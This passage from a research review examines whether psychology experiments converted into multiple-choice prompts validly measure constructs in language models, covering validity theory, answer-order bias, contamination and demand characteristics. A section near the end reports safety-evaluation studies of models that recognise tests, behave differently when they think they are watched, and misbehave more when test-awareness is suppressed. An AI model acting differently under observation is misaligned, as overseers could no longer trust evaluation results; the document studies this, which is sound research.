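In human studies, experimenters often include a *manipulation check*, such as asking participants afterwards whether they felt under pressure. If a model replies "yes", that is weak evidence, because the reply is one more response to text. A more informative check changes something that should matter only if social pressure is at work, although such checks are better at exposing a bad manipulation than at confirming a good one. For example, the experimenter could keep the seven scripted answers but tell the model that nobody will see its own answer. If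 the model followed the majority just as often, fear of standing out would be a poor explanation. If it followed the majority less often, that would be some evidence of social pressure, but the model might also have learned from its training text that people conform less in private.

Groups can also influence people without pressuring them. Some of Asch's students decided that the group was right, and a model could likewise treat seven matching answers as evidence. A text version might preserve this reason for following the group but lose the discomfort of disagreeing out loud. It would then measure an identifiable part of what Asch's experiment measured.

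Conversely, a model may read more into a manipulation than the experimenter intended. Lin describes an experiment by Gui and Toubia (2023) in which a language model, now long out of date, was told that a product cost $8 instead of $5. It inferred that competitors' prices and past prices had changed too, with the odd result that simulated purchases at first rose with the price. Stating the other prices in the prompt would prevent the inference but also draw attention to details that a shopper might ignore.

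Response measures can fail in a similar way. In another study that Lin discusses, Elyoseph and colleagues (2023) found that an early version of ChatGPT reached expert-level scores on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale. Its free-text answers showed that it could describe emotions appropriately. In people, this ability suggests awareness of their own and others' feelings, but a system trained on a vast amount of writing about emotion may have it without any such awareness.

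### Three theories of validity

The remaining premise is that something in the model plays the role that the construct plays in people. The evidence needed to support this premise depends on what makes a test valid, and psychologists have three main theories of validity.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the *nomological network*, a web of lawful relations between constructs and observable behaviour. In this theory, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the web. Conformity, for instance, is whatever increases as a majority grows from one person to three, drops when one partner tells the truth, and shows up in other situations where a group is wrong. A test is valid to the extent that its scores have the relations the network predicts.

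*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the main statistical check. Two tests of the same construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with tests of other constructs. Psychologists call the first pattern *convergent validity* and the second *discriminant validity*. In the simplest model, the standardised scores on two tests are

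x₁ = λ₁C + e₁ and x₂ = λ₂C + e₂,

where C is the test-taker's standardised level of the construct, each λ is how strongly that test reflects it, and the errors e₁ and e₂ are unrelated to C and to each other. The correlation between the tests is then λ₁λ₂. If the values of λ are 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.56. To apply this to the line test, a researcher would give several conformity tests to many models and see whether those that yield on one also yield on the others.

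Samuel Messick and Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than to the test itself, and that the researcher has to defend every step from the score to that interpretation or use. Suppose a company wants a model to review the work of other AI agents and needs to know whether it will abandon a correct judgement when they outvote it. The company would need evidence that the line-judgement items resemble real disputes, that the result holds under other wordings, and that models that give in on these items also give in when reviewing work. It would not have to settle whether the model has anything like human conformity. But it could not rely on the human evidence for the test because, as Lin points out, changing the respondent changes what the score could mean.

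The strictest of the theories, set out in *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), holds that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. For the line test, a researcher would have to find an internal state that makes a model yield more when the state is stronger. With access to the model's internals, the researcher could alter a candidate component and run the test again. The alteration would have to change how often the model follows the majority without changing its accuracy when it answers alone, so a general increase in errors would not be enough.

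### The case for networks, and the trouble with correlations

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. He thinks the causal theory requires more than researchers can currently show. They have traced some narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers, to a model's internal components, but not broad capabilities such as reasoning. He also objects that Messick and Kane's theory gives little help in defining "reasoning" or "morality". Kane himself accepted that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

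A network of expected relations between constructs supplies that meaning. Researchers can start testing one immediately, because it is much easier to give dozens of tests to the same models than to the same people. Freiesleben would begin with the human network, since people who hear that a model can "reason" will understand the word in its everyday sense. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If a model did very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, either the tests or the network would be wrong, and researchers could not tell which from the results alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, but he allows that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a model than in a person.

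The best objection comes from Borsboom and colleagues, who write that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". This follows from the equations above, where the correlation is λ₁λ₂ whatever C stands for. If two conformity tests both print a group's answers just before the question, a general tendency to repeat earlier text could make their scores correlate at 0.56, just as conformity would.

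Freiesleben answers that if a real cause exists, correlations will be among its effects, so a test that lacks them has failed a necessary condition. If no such cause exists, he thinks a good fit with the network still gives some justification for describing models in psychological terms. This reasonably defends using the vocabulary, but it doesn't show that both versions measure the same construct, because different causes can produce the same correlations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) treats this as a central risk of replacing human respondents with models, because the two may give similar answers from quite different internal representations.

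The objection is stronger for language models in one respect, because they have learned from text in which people describe how traits go together. A model that plays a hundred characters could reproduce the human network from those descriptions alone. Lin warns that models' answers to familiar questionnaires can look well organised until the wording changes. Comparing a hundred different models avoids this difficulty, but more capable models may do better on nearly every test, which would make all the scores correlate. Discriminant evidence is therefore especially valuable. A conformity score would be much harder to explain away if it were unrelated both to general ability and to a measure of how readily a model repeats earlier text.

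### Human construct, machine construct or behaviour on a test

Researchers who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what a model's score measures. One position is that it measures the same construct as a person's score. Asch, too, had to infer conformity in his students without knowing what was happening in their brains. If a model judged correctly alone, yielded to a majority and recovered when it had one ally, across many tasks and wordings, it would seem arbitrary to refuse to call this conformity because the model is a computer program. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) turns this position into testable hypotheses, including that models' answers will show convergent and discriminant validity, and that the psychological relationships inferred from them will match those inferred from people's answers.

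When two people behave alike, there is some reason to infer similar causes, because people have similar brains and bodies and grow up among other people. Researchers can't rely on those similarities with a language model, so they need other evidence for the inference, and good results on one converted test do not provide enough.

A second position is that researchers can measure only constructs redefined for machines. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) argues that human anxiety presupposes experience over time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, none of which researchers have established in current language models. A model's agreement with "I worry about the future" may therefore not refer to anything. Lin proposes "computational analogs", which preserve a construct's role in a theory but not its human mechanism.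 For example, conscientiousness in a language model could mean well-organised responses and careful instruction-following, but not effortful self-discipline. Test writers should then replace statements about inner life with scenarios in which the model's choices reveal the behaviour. Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues (2024), in *Is Machine Psychology here?*, also suggest developing separate constructs and tests for language models.

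Once a construct is redefined for machines, it no longer supports direct comparison with people. Löhn and colleagues accept this and advise against comparing human and model scores for now. Redefinition also lets researchers define the construct around whatever their model happens to do well, so the new definition should make predictions that could fail. For example, if conscientiousness in a model means following instructions carefully, models with high scores should miss fewer steps in a long task outside the test.

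The most cautious position is that the score describes only behaviour on the test. Its advocates can point out that every other interpretation adds an assumption. The statement "With this wording, the model chose the majority's letter on 40% of the items it got right alone" is precise, other researchers can check it, and it remains true whatever anyone later discovers about the model's internals. It also doesn't encourage readers to imagine that the model was nervous.

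But most people care about rows of equals signs only as a way to predict whether the model will give way in other situations. To make that prediction, they need some idea of which situations are alike, and that idea is already the beginning of a construct. The cautious reading is the right starting point for a single fixed protocol because the data support it without further assumptions. Researchers who want to say more need evidence from other tests and situations.

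### Different things with the same name

Much of the confusion comes from the *jingle fallacy*, which is treating two things as one because they share a name. In human psychology, researchers have used "self-control" both for how long a child waits and for adults' reports of the child's behaviour, although the two predict different things. The mistake is even easier to make with language models, because a multiple-choice conversion usually keeps the name of the original experiment. If a paper's title uses "conformity" for the share of answers that match the majority, it assumes that this share measures conformity, which the paper still needs to show.

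Lin proposes that the name researchers use should depend on their evidence. By default, they should name the behaviour they recorded. They may use an "analogous" label, such as "conscientiousness-analogous response patterns", if they argue explicitly that the behaviour has part of the construct's role in a theory. They should use the plain human word only if they have shown that the measurements are equivalent, which Lin says rarely happens without explicit testing. In one example, he writes "self-referential response consistency" instead of "LLM selfhood". By the same rule, the result of the line test would be called a "majority-answer shift". These labels are clumsy, but they make readers less likely to assume, for example, that a model in the line test wants to belong.

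### How often researchers check

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the broadest review of current practice, 29 expert reviewers examined 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. At least some items were multiple-choice in 40.0% of the benchmarks, and all items were in 18.5%.

| What the article did | Share of benchmarks | Approximate number |
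|---|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 348 |
| Presented evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 238 |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% | 157 |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% | 144 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% | 71 |

The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions that articles did offer to be contested, because the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. The figure for validity evidence is generous, since it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design better captured what users want. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of these benchmarks test skills such as reasoning or coding, so the review is only indirect evidence about converted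 psychological experiments.

Löhn and colleagues reviewed 25 studies from June 2022 to September 2023 that used 34 psychological tests to investigate 12 constructs, with a mixture of fixed and free responses. Twenty of the studies included GPT-3 or a newer GPT model, and all the models are now old. Five studies did not address validity, 13 discussed it without investigating it, and seven investigated it in at least one way, whether or not the results were favourable. None of the 25 provided evidence that it met all of the review's requirements, which also covered reliability and exposure to the test material during training.

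Researchers who study theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want, have often turned tasks that adults act out with dolls for children into written stories. Löhn and colleagues argue in their review that such a change requires new evidence of validity, and they found none in the studies they analysed. Nine of the 25 studies reworded items or wrote new ones to make it less likely that models had seen them. Only one of the nine, a study of anxiety by Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023), offered evidence that the changed items were still valid. The answers to the original and reworded items were correlated, and the final scores did not differ significantly. Rewording had therefore not changed the result much, but both versions could still have measured something other than anxiety.

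## What the answer options add to the score

A school science question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and lists heat, light, solar and electrical as options A to D. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model now well out of date, chose A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reordered the options to put heat at B, C and D in turn, and the model still chose A every time. On a test that always listed heat first, the model would have appeared to know the answer.

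*Option bias*, a tendency to choose an answer for its position or label rather than its content, can also affect psychological tests, such as a line test in which the majority always says A.

### Position bias and label bias

A model with *position bias* tends to pick the answer in a particular place in the list, such as the first, while a model with *label bias* tends to pick the answer with a particular symbol, such as the letter A, wherever it appears. The two biases look identical in an ordinary list because A always comes first. A researcher can separate them by leaving the answers in place and shuffling the letters, or by removing the letters and having the model write out its choice.

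Early work traced models' preferences for certain answers mainly to the letter labels. A 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues, reviewed in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), tested models that are now long out of date. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the options, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Removing the letters made GPT-3.5's accuracy depend much less on the position of the correct answer. Other researchers found a preference for the last option, so there is no general rule about which answer a model will favour.

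Most recent studies reorder the answers and count *flips*, the questions on which the model switches to an answer with different content. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) did this with written answers from four small or older models. On MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, the flip rate was 20% for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an easier set of school science questions, the rate ranged from 6% to 30%.

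Some flips happen by chance, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same text. Ok and colleagues tested this on 535 MMLU questions with three OpenAI models, all older or cheaper than the company's best model of late 2026.

| Model | Answers that changed when asked again in the same order | Answers that changed when the options moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
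| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

GPT-6 Luna was the only model for which reordering the options clearly mattered more than repeating the same question. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) gives similar evidence from an American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed 0.5% to 6.2% of answers for the stronger models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25% to 30% for the small ones. So option order is a minor problem for the better models in these studies on questions with right answers.

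### How a fixed order can reverse a ranking

Suppose a researcher gives two models a conformity test with two options per item. Model 1 picks the conforming answer 80% of the time when that answer is option A and 40% of the time when it is option B. Model 2 picks it 70% of the time in either position.

| | Conforming answer at A | Conforming answer at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
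| Model 2 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the conforming answer is always A, Model 1 seems to conform more. Averaging both orders reverses the ranking.

However, the average can count some of Model 1's choices as conformity even when the content of the answers made no difference. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same text and never leans towards B. It must then conform on 40% of the items in both orders, resist on 20% in both orders, and choose A on the other 40% regardless of which answer is labelled A. The average counts half of that last group as conformity.

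Ok and colleagues show that the overall preference for certain letters has exactly two components. If every answer appears equally often in every position, then

imbalance = flip rate × skew.

The imbalance is the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, and the skew is the same quantity for only the items that flip. Model 1 chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%, so its imbalance is 0.2. Its flip rate is 0.4, and since all its flipping answers are A, its skew is 0.5. A third model could flip on 80% of the items, choosing A on three quarters of those and B on the rest. It could have the same imbalance of 0.2, even though only 20% of its items would have a stable answer, compared with 60% for Model 1.

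The two components also behave differently. Across 41 freely downloadable models and 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, Ok and colleagues found that more accurate models flipped much less (correlation −0.95). Flips occurred mostly on questions where a model's two leading options had nearly equal probabilities, while the skew followed the model's general preference for particular letters.

### Why psychological items are more exposed

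Models flip their answers more often when a decision is close, which is a problem for psychological tests. Suppose a model's preference for A doubles the odds of an answer listed as A and halves them when the same answer is listed as B. If the model would otherwise choose the correct answer to a knowledge question 99% of the time, its score varies only between 98% and 99.5%. If it has no preference between two answers to a moral dilemma, the probability of choosing one of them varies between 33% and 67%. Psychological items often have no correct answer for the model to favor, so a small format effect can outweigh a weak preference.

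*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) presented leading models with conflicts between values in both orders and found that their choices were generally most stable where their preferences were most extreme. In a dilemma about chemotherapy, for example, the models chose honesty 99.1% of the time, and reversing the order changed only 2.7% of choices.

Weaker preferences can be much less stable. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two attributes a future update should improve. Swapping the options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Terra or Gemma 4 31B, but it changed the winner in nearly half of the pairs on which Claude Sonnet 5 or Qwen3.8-27B had a clear winner. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), one moral principle never came last in models' rankings under the original order but came last in four when the options were reversed. Not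 every test shows such large effects. In *PerSo* (2026), which asks about two people trying to persuade someone, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. These studies used different models and items, so they cannot show exactly how much more sensitive psychological items are to option order.

The order of answer options affects people too. Didenko and colleagues cite survey research in which people tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) describes order effects in human surveys as generally modest. But with models built on Phi-3-mini, reversing a response scale moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale. Phi-3-mini is very small, so this result is weak evidence about stronger models.

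### GYROval and its fixed order

GYROval shows how option bias can enter a carefully designed test. Didenko and colleagues wanted to measure cultural values in 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all older than the strongest models of late 2026. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 224 scenarios, each with two defensible actions, and had experts screen them. The test has two scales, sacred–secular and obedient–emancipative, and a model's score on each is the share of its choices that are secular or "emancipative", respectively. New scenarios are less likely than published survey questions to have appeared in training data, but they lack the surveys' validation.

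Every model saw the options in the same order. A word-matching program identified the option that counted toward the score in 141 items, and it was Option 2 in 129 of them. A model that simply preferred second options would therefore score as both secular and emancipative. An earlier pilot found no substantial order effect, but its records don't include the models, the number of items or the size of any effect. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to repeat the test in both orders with some of the models.

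They could have balanced the order of the options without adding runs. Most models answered each item 30 times at temperature zero, and the typical model repeated its answer about 99.5% of the time. Using each order for 15 of those runs would have revealed any preference for the second option.

The benchmark's main finding is that the models' rankings remain fairly similar across topics, roles, languages and temperatures. Option bias could contribute to this stability, because a model that prefers Option 2 might do so in all of those conditions. Didenko and colleagues also reversed choices in several small models by adding a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two kinds of answer. They interpret the pattern as value-related, but it could partly represent "Option 2".

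### What a forced choice leaves out

A *forced-choice* item gives the model no way to say "it depends", ask a question or decline. A sensible person asked whether to report a colleague might first want to know what the colleague had done. Didenko and colleagues mention a small check on CDEval, the benchmark whose format they used. When GPT-4 could answer CDEval's scenarios freely, five of six replies favoured neither side, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference in all six cases.

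Adding answer options can help, but it changes the question. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave people moral dilemmas with either the two original actions alone or those two plus a compromise and a reframed alternative. If someone picks one of the two actions but prefers the compromise when it is available, their first choice shows which of two unattractive options they preferred, not what they would do.

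An "unknown" option lets a model abstain, but its position in the list affects how often the model does so. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a single model on questions about social bias. The model abstained 92.6% of the time when "unknown" came first and about 95.3% when it came later. On 7.8% of the items, moving the options switched the model between abstaining and answering.

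Options can also reveal what the test is about. Asch's students saw three numbered lines, and nothing on the cards mentioned conformity. A text item that offers "Go along with the group" and "Trust your own judgement" practically names the construct, and a model may choose whichever sounds better. Style can also affect the choice. GYROval's second options are slightly longer than its first and contain nearly twice as many hedging words, so a model might choose them for their cautious tone. Swapping the order would not fix this, because each option would keep its wording.

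### Option probabilities and written answers

A researcher can read the letter the model writes or check the probability it assigns to each letter as the next piece of text, which gives more information. Phi-3-mini chose A in all four versions of the radiator question, but "heat" still had 44% of the probability assigned to the options when it was option B or C. The letters alone did not show that the model had partly recognised the right answer.

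However, this method usually compares only the permitted letters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting its reply with A, a 1% chance of starting with B and a 97% chance of starting with "It depends". A has 67% of the probability among the permitted letters, so the program records a fairly confident choice that the model would almost never have written. Aher and colleagues' "validity rate", the total probability of the permitted answers, would be only 3%, which would reveal the problem.

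Many companies don't release these probabilities. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) worked around this in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, which tested 28 models, all now old. They sampled several written replies to each moral scenario, used rules to match each reply to one of two actions, and counted how often each action came up. They averaged the results over both option orders and three question forms. Most models chose the common-sense action when one was clearly better and were uncertain when neither was. Some answered each form confidently but changed their answer between forms, so using only one form would have made their answers look like firm moral beliefs.

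Letting a model reason before it writes an answer does not reliably remove option bias. Hanna and Feng found that reasoning made Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy depend much less on the position of the correct answer, but the flip rate only fell from 55% to 53%, so more than half of the model's choices still depended on the order of the options.

### The same questions in three formats

Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how much a result depends on giving the model a list of answers. They took 360 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one, the passage describes a boy and a girl talking to their maths teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. Half of the passages contain the answer, and for the rest the correct answer is "unknown".

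The models answered in a closed format with three options, on rating scales of agreement with statements such as "The boy is bad at math", and in their own words. For the passages without an answer, the bias score is

bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1),

where s is the share of stereotyped answers among those that name someone. A positive score, here in percentage points, means that the errors favour the stereotype.

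| Model | Closed | Rating scale | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 2.5 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.8 | −0.1 | 9.2 |

Mistral has the highest bias score in the closed format and the lowest in the open one, while Gemma moves from lowest to highest. The closed format raised Mistral's score mainly by making it name someone more often. Its accuracy, which here means the share of "unknown" answers, was 63.5% in the closed format and 97.5% in the open one. When Mistral did name someone, its answers were no less stereotyped in the open format. The formula for s implies that about 72% of them were stereotyped in the closed format and about 78% in the open one, although the second figure rests on only about 90 replies.

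The rating scales also concealed bias when equally strong ratings in opposite directions cancelled out. Gemma's average was close to zero, even though 24.4% of its ratings agreed strongly with the stereotype. People often use the middle of a scale to express neutrality, but these models seldom did. Didenko and colleagues cite a larger study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. People who agreed with statements worded in one direction tended to disagree with statements worded in the other (correlations of −0.69 to −0.82), whereas models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too (0.61 to 0.81). This suggests that many of the models simply tended to agree.

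Merzlyakova and colleagues also compared the models' answers with Americans' answers to 158 survey questions about gender. Mistral was closest to the human answers in the closed format and furthest from them on the rating scales. This reversal is weaker evidence because the researchers had to combine separate ratings into an artificial distribution before making the comparison.

The study's three models are small and old, and stronger models might be less sensitive to format. Changing the format also changed the task, since a rating scale presents one statement at a time and has no "unknown" option. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, sorted the open replies into categories and sometimes recorded a substantive answer as "unknown", which would make the open format look less biased than it was. Because of the reversals, one format is not enough to rank these three models, and it remains unclear which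 ranking is right.

### How far balancing repairs the score

Coding errors like Qwen's are one of the best reasons to keep multiple choice. Hanna and Feng had GPT-4.1 mini answer MMLU questions without seeing the options, then matched its replies to them. Its accuracy was 81.6% when a language model did the matching and 46.7% when a program compared the wording. When a model answers with a letter, researchers don't have to judge which option it meant, and they can balance option order by design.

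Balancing often works well for overall scores. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the model JEV on pairs of political statements. About 9% of its choices changed with the order, compared with 1.4% when the same request was repeated, but the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982. Balancing can also confirm a surprising result. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash approved of harmful sacrifices that other models rejected. When the researchers reversed the rating scale, Gemini switched from high numbers to low ones, which expressed the same opinion.

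Asking every two-option item in both orders balances the positions of the answers. For items with four options, rotating the options puts each answer in every position once. Reversing the order once is not enough, because it only swaps A with D and B with C, so any preference for the outer letters over the inner ones can still affect the score.

Another remedy, *calibration*, takes less computation. The researcher estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that preference out of its option probabilities. Commercial models seldom provide these probabilities, so the method can rarely be used on them. Ok and colleagues compared calibration with combining each order and its reversal, on questions with at least three options. On average, moving all the correct answers to one letter could change a model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. Calibration reduced this to 9.6, combining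 orders to 8.2, and using both to 5.3. But calibration left the flip rate almost unchanged, and changing the order still reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs, the same share as without calibration. Combining orders lowered this share to 10.6%.

Combining orders also raised the share of questions that models got wrong in every order by 6.2 points, more than the 2.8-point gain in accuracy. Researchers could not detect this problem on a psychological item without a correct answer, and they might mistake a stable choice for a genuine preference.

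Balancing therefore removes a model's general preference for a position from its average score, which is enough to correct the ranking in the example of the two models. But if a model chooses A whatever A says, its answers still show no preference about the content. Such items pull the score towards 50%, so a model that ignores the content can look like one with moderate views. Researchers can distinguish the two by reporting the flip rate next to the score and repeating some items in the same order to see how many flips are due to chance. To find out whether the model would have given either answer without the list, they need to ask at least some items as open questions and have people check a sample of the coded answers.

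## When the model recognises the experiment or refuses to take part

Even if a model picks the same answer in every option order, that answer may reveal little about the model, because it may have read about the experiment. *Training-data exposure* means that the text a model learned from contains an experiment, its items or its known results. Classic studies are especially exposed because, as Bose points out, that text describes the experiments and what participants did in detail.

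If a model follows a wrong majority about as often as Asch's students did, there are at least four possible explanations besides option bias.

| Explanation | Why the model follows the majority | If the prompt hides the experiment's name | If the content is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing tendency | It gives way to majorities in general | The effect remains | The effect remains |
| Recall | It has read that about a third of answers followed the majority | The effect remains if the items are familiar | The effect shrinks or disappears |
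| Playing the participant | It recognises the experiment and acts as a good participant would | The effect disappears, unless other cues reveal the experiment | The effect remains if the model still recognises the design |
| Extrapolation | It continues the text in the way people usually behave in such situations | The effect remains | The effect remains if people have written about similar situations |

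New content can therefore provide evidence that a model is not recalling its answers, but it cannot show whether those answers reflect a standing tendency or extrapolation. The difference may not matter to a company that needs to know whether its AI reviewer will give way, but it matters to researchers who want to learn about a human psychological process or predict behaviour in situations that people seldom write about. The 2025 paper *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* argues that models cannot simulate people in new scenarios too far from their training data.

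### Demand characteristics

Human participants also guess what an experiment is about. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) describes asking some acquaintances for a favour and then telling them to do five push-ups. They tended to ask "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in an experiment, typically asked "Where?" when told to do the same. In another informal test, people added up rows of random numbers for hours, even though a card told them to tear up each sheet as soon as they finished it.

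Orne argued that participants want the study to succeed. They try to work out its purpose and then, largely without realising it, behave in ways that support the hypothesis. He called the cues that reveal the hypothesis *demand characteristics*. These cues include campus rumours, the look of the laboratory and the procedure. For example, if an experimenter gives the same test before and after a treatment, any student can tell that the scores are expected to change.

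These cues can produce an effect on their own. Orne and a colleague had people spend four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich. One group signed alarming release forms and had a red "panic button", as in studies of sensory deprivation. The other group had no button and was told they were control subjects. Nobody was deprived of anything, but the groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures. Only six of those differences were statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% level, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single measure.

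A text item can also have demand characteristics, such as seven identical wrong answers in a row or an option that names the construct. But a model that recognises the item's purpose does not necessarily produce a more human-like result. Orne suspected that such cues work best when they are not obvious, because people who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest".

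### What models know about tests

*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models' knowledge of four popular questionnaires on personality, values, morality and "dark" traits. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all predate the strongest models of late 2026. When the researchers removed the key word from a statement, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When asked to choose answers that would produce a particular score, GPT-5 missed by an average of 0.10 points per item, compared with 1.73 for random answers on a five-point scale.

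Memory doesn't explain all of these results. The models were also very good at matching statements to the traits they measure, but the wording alone can make the match obvious, as with "reserved" and extraversion. When the models tried to reproduce whole statements from the questionnaire's name and the item number, their versions were on average no closer to the originals than a short definition of the trait was. GPT-5's ability to hit a target score on request shows that it could produce a chosen personality profile if something in the prompt led it to, but not that a model aims for a target score when nobody asks.

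Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, found signs of this kind of influence. They addressed older versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients, asked them open questions, and then gave them clinical questionnaires with fixed answer scales. On a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, ChatGPT's extended-thinking mode scored 12 out of 21, which is moderate anxiety in people, when it received the items one at a time, and 0 when it received them all at once. When shown all the items, ChatGPT and Grok often named the questionnaire and gave healthy answers. Gemini often named it too but still reported symptoms, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's anxiety score rose from 15 to 19. Showing all the items together also makes it easier to give consistent answers, so recognition may not explain the whole change.

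The therapist's manner also affected the scores. Anxiety scores were moderate or severe in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist, 96% with a cognitive therapist, and none with a neutral or professionally distant one. A sympathetic therapist is a demand characteristic, since therapists normally talk to people who have something wrong with them.

Most of the other evidence comes from safety tests, in which researchers check whether a model will do something harmful. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that recognises a test may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it would less often mention being tested. In some cases the model then became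 more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

Other results are less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others. This difference is only a correlation, and more obvious hazards might have prompted both the suspicion and the caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' behaviour was little affected by their stating that they were being tested. So a model that mentions a test has not necessarily changed its answer because of the test. A model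 can also recognise a test without mentioning it, which is why *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats stated awareness as only one form of evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed such awareness in about 9% of transcripts in one safety evaluation.

### PsyAgentBench

A more direct approach is to vary the cues and see whether the effect changes, as Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, does for classic psychology experiments. In the *named* condition, the prompt identifies the experiment, for instance as a replication of Asch's conformity study. In the *blind* condition, the prompt presents the same task as routine work, with no psychological vocabulary. Each task also has a textbook version and an invented one with the same structure. For example, the invented version of Asch's line task uses strings of made-up symbols, and a fictional logistics failure replaces the disease outbreak in a well-known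 framing problem.

Bose also varied the model's persona. The prompt described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony in some trials, as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing in others, and gave no persona in the rest. Bose ran each of the resulting twelve combinations per experiment with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items per seed. The 41,904 released trials cover seven experiments, two of which failed as conversions.

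In three of the five remaining tasks, the model had to choose between options. In the anchoring task it had to give a numerical estimate, and in the minimal-group task it had to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups. All replies had to follow a fixed data format. The table gives the no-persona results for gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

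| Task and measure | Response | Textbook, blind | Textbook, named | Invented, blind | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asch: answers that followed the wrong majority | Choice | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% | about 37% |
| Framing: extra choices of the safe option when outcomes are gains | Choice | 2.0 points | 61.9 points | 1.9 points | 78.7 points | about 50 points |
| Sunk cost: extra decisions to continue after an earlier investment | Choice | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | about 35 points |
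| Anchoring: 0 means no influence, 1 means repeating the anchor | Number | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | about 0.49 |
| Minimal groups: refusals | Points | 14.4% | 23.8% | 19.4% | 10.0% | not given |

A standing tendency to conform doesn't easily explain the result, because gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority in the blind condition. Recalling the published human rate doesn't explain it well either, because the model's 83.3% is more than twice that rate. The model seems to have been playing the role of a participant. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then overrode it, writing that it was following the group's consensus. Orne's students might have biased their answers against the expected result if an experimenter had told them so plainly what the study was about.

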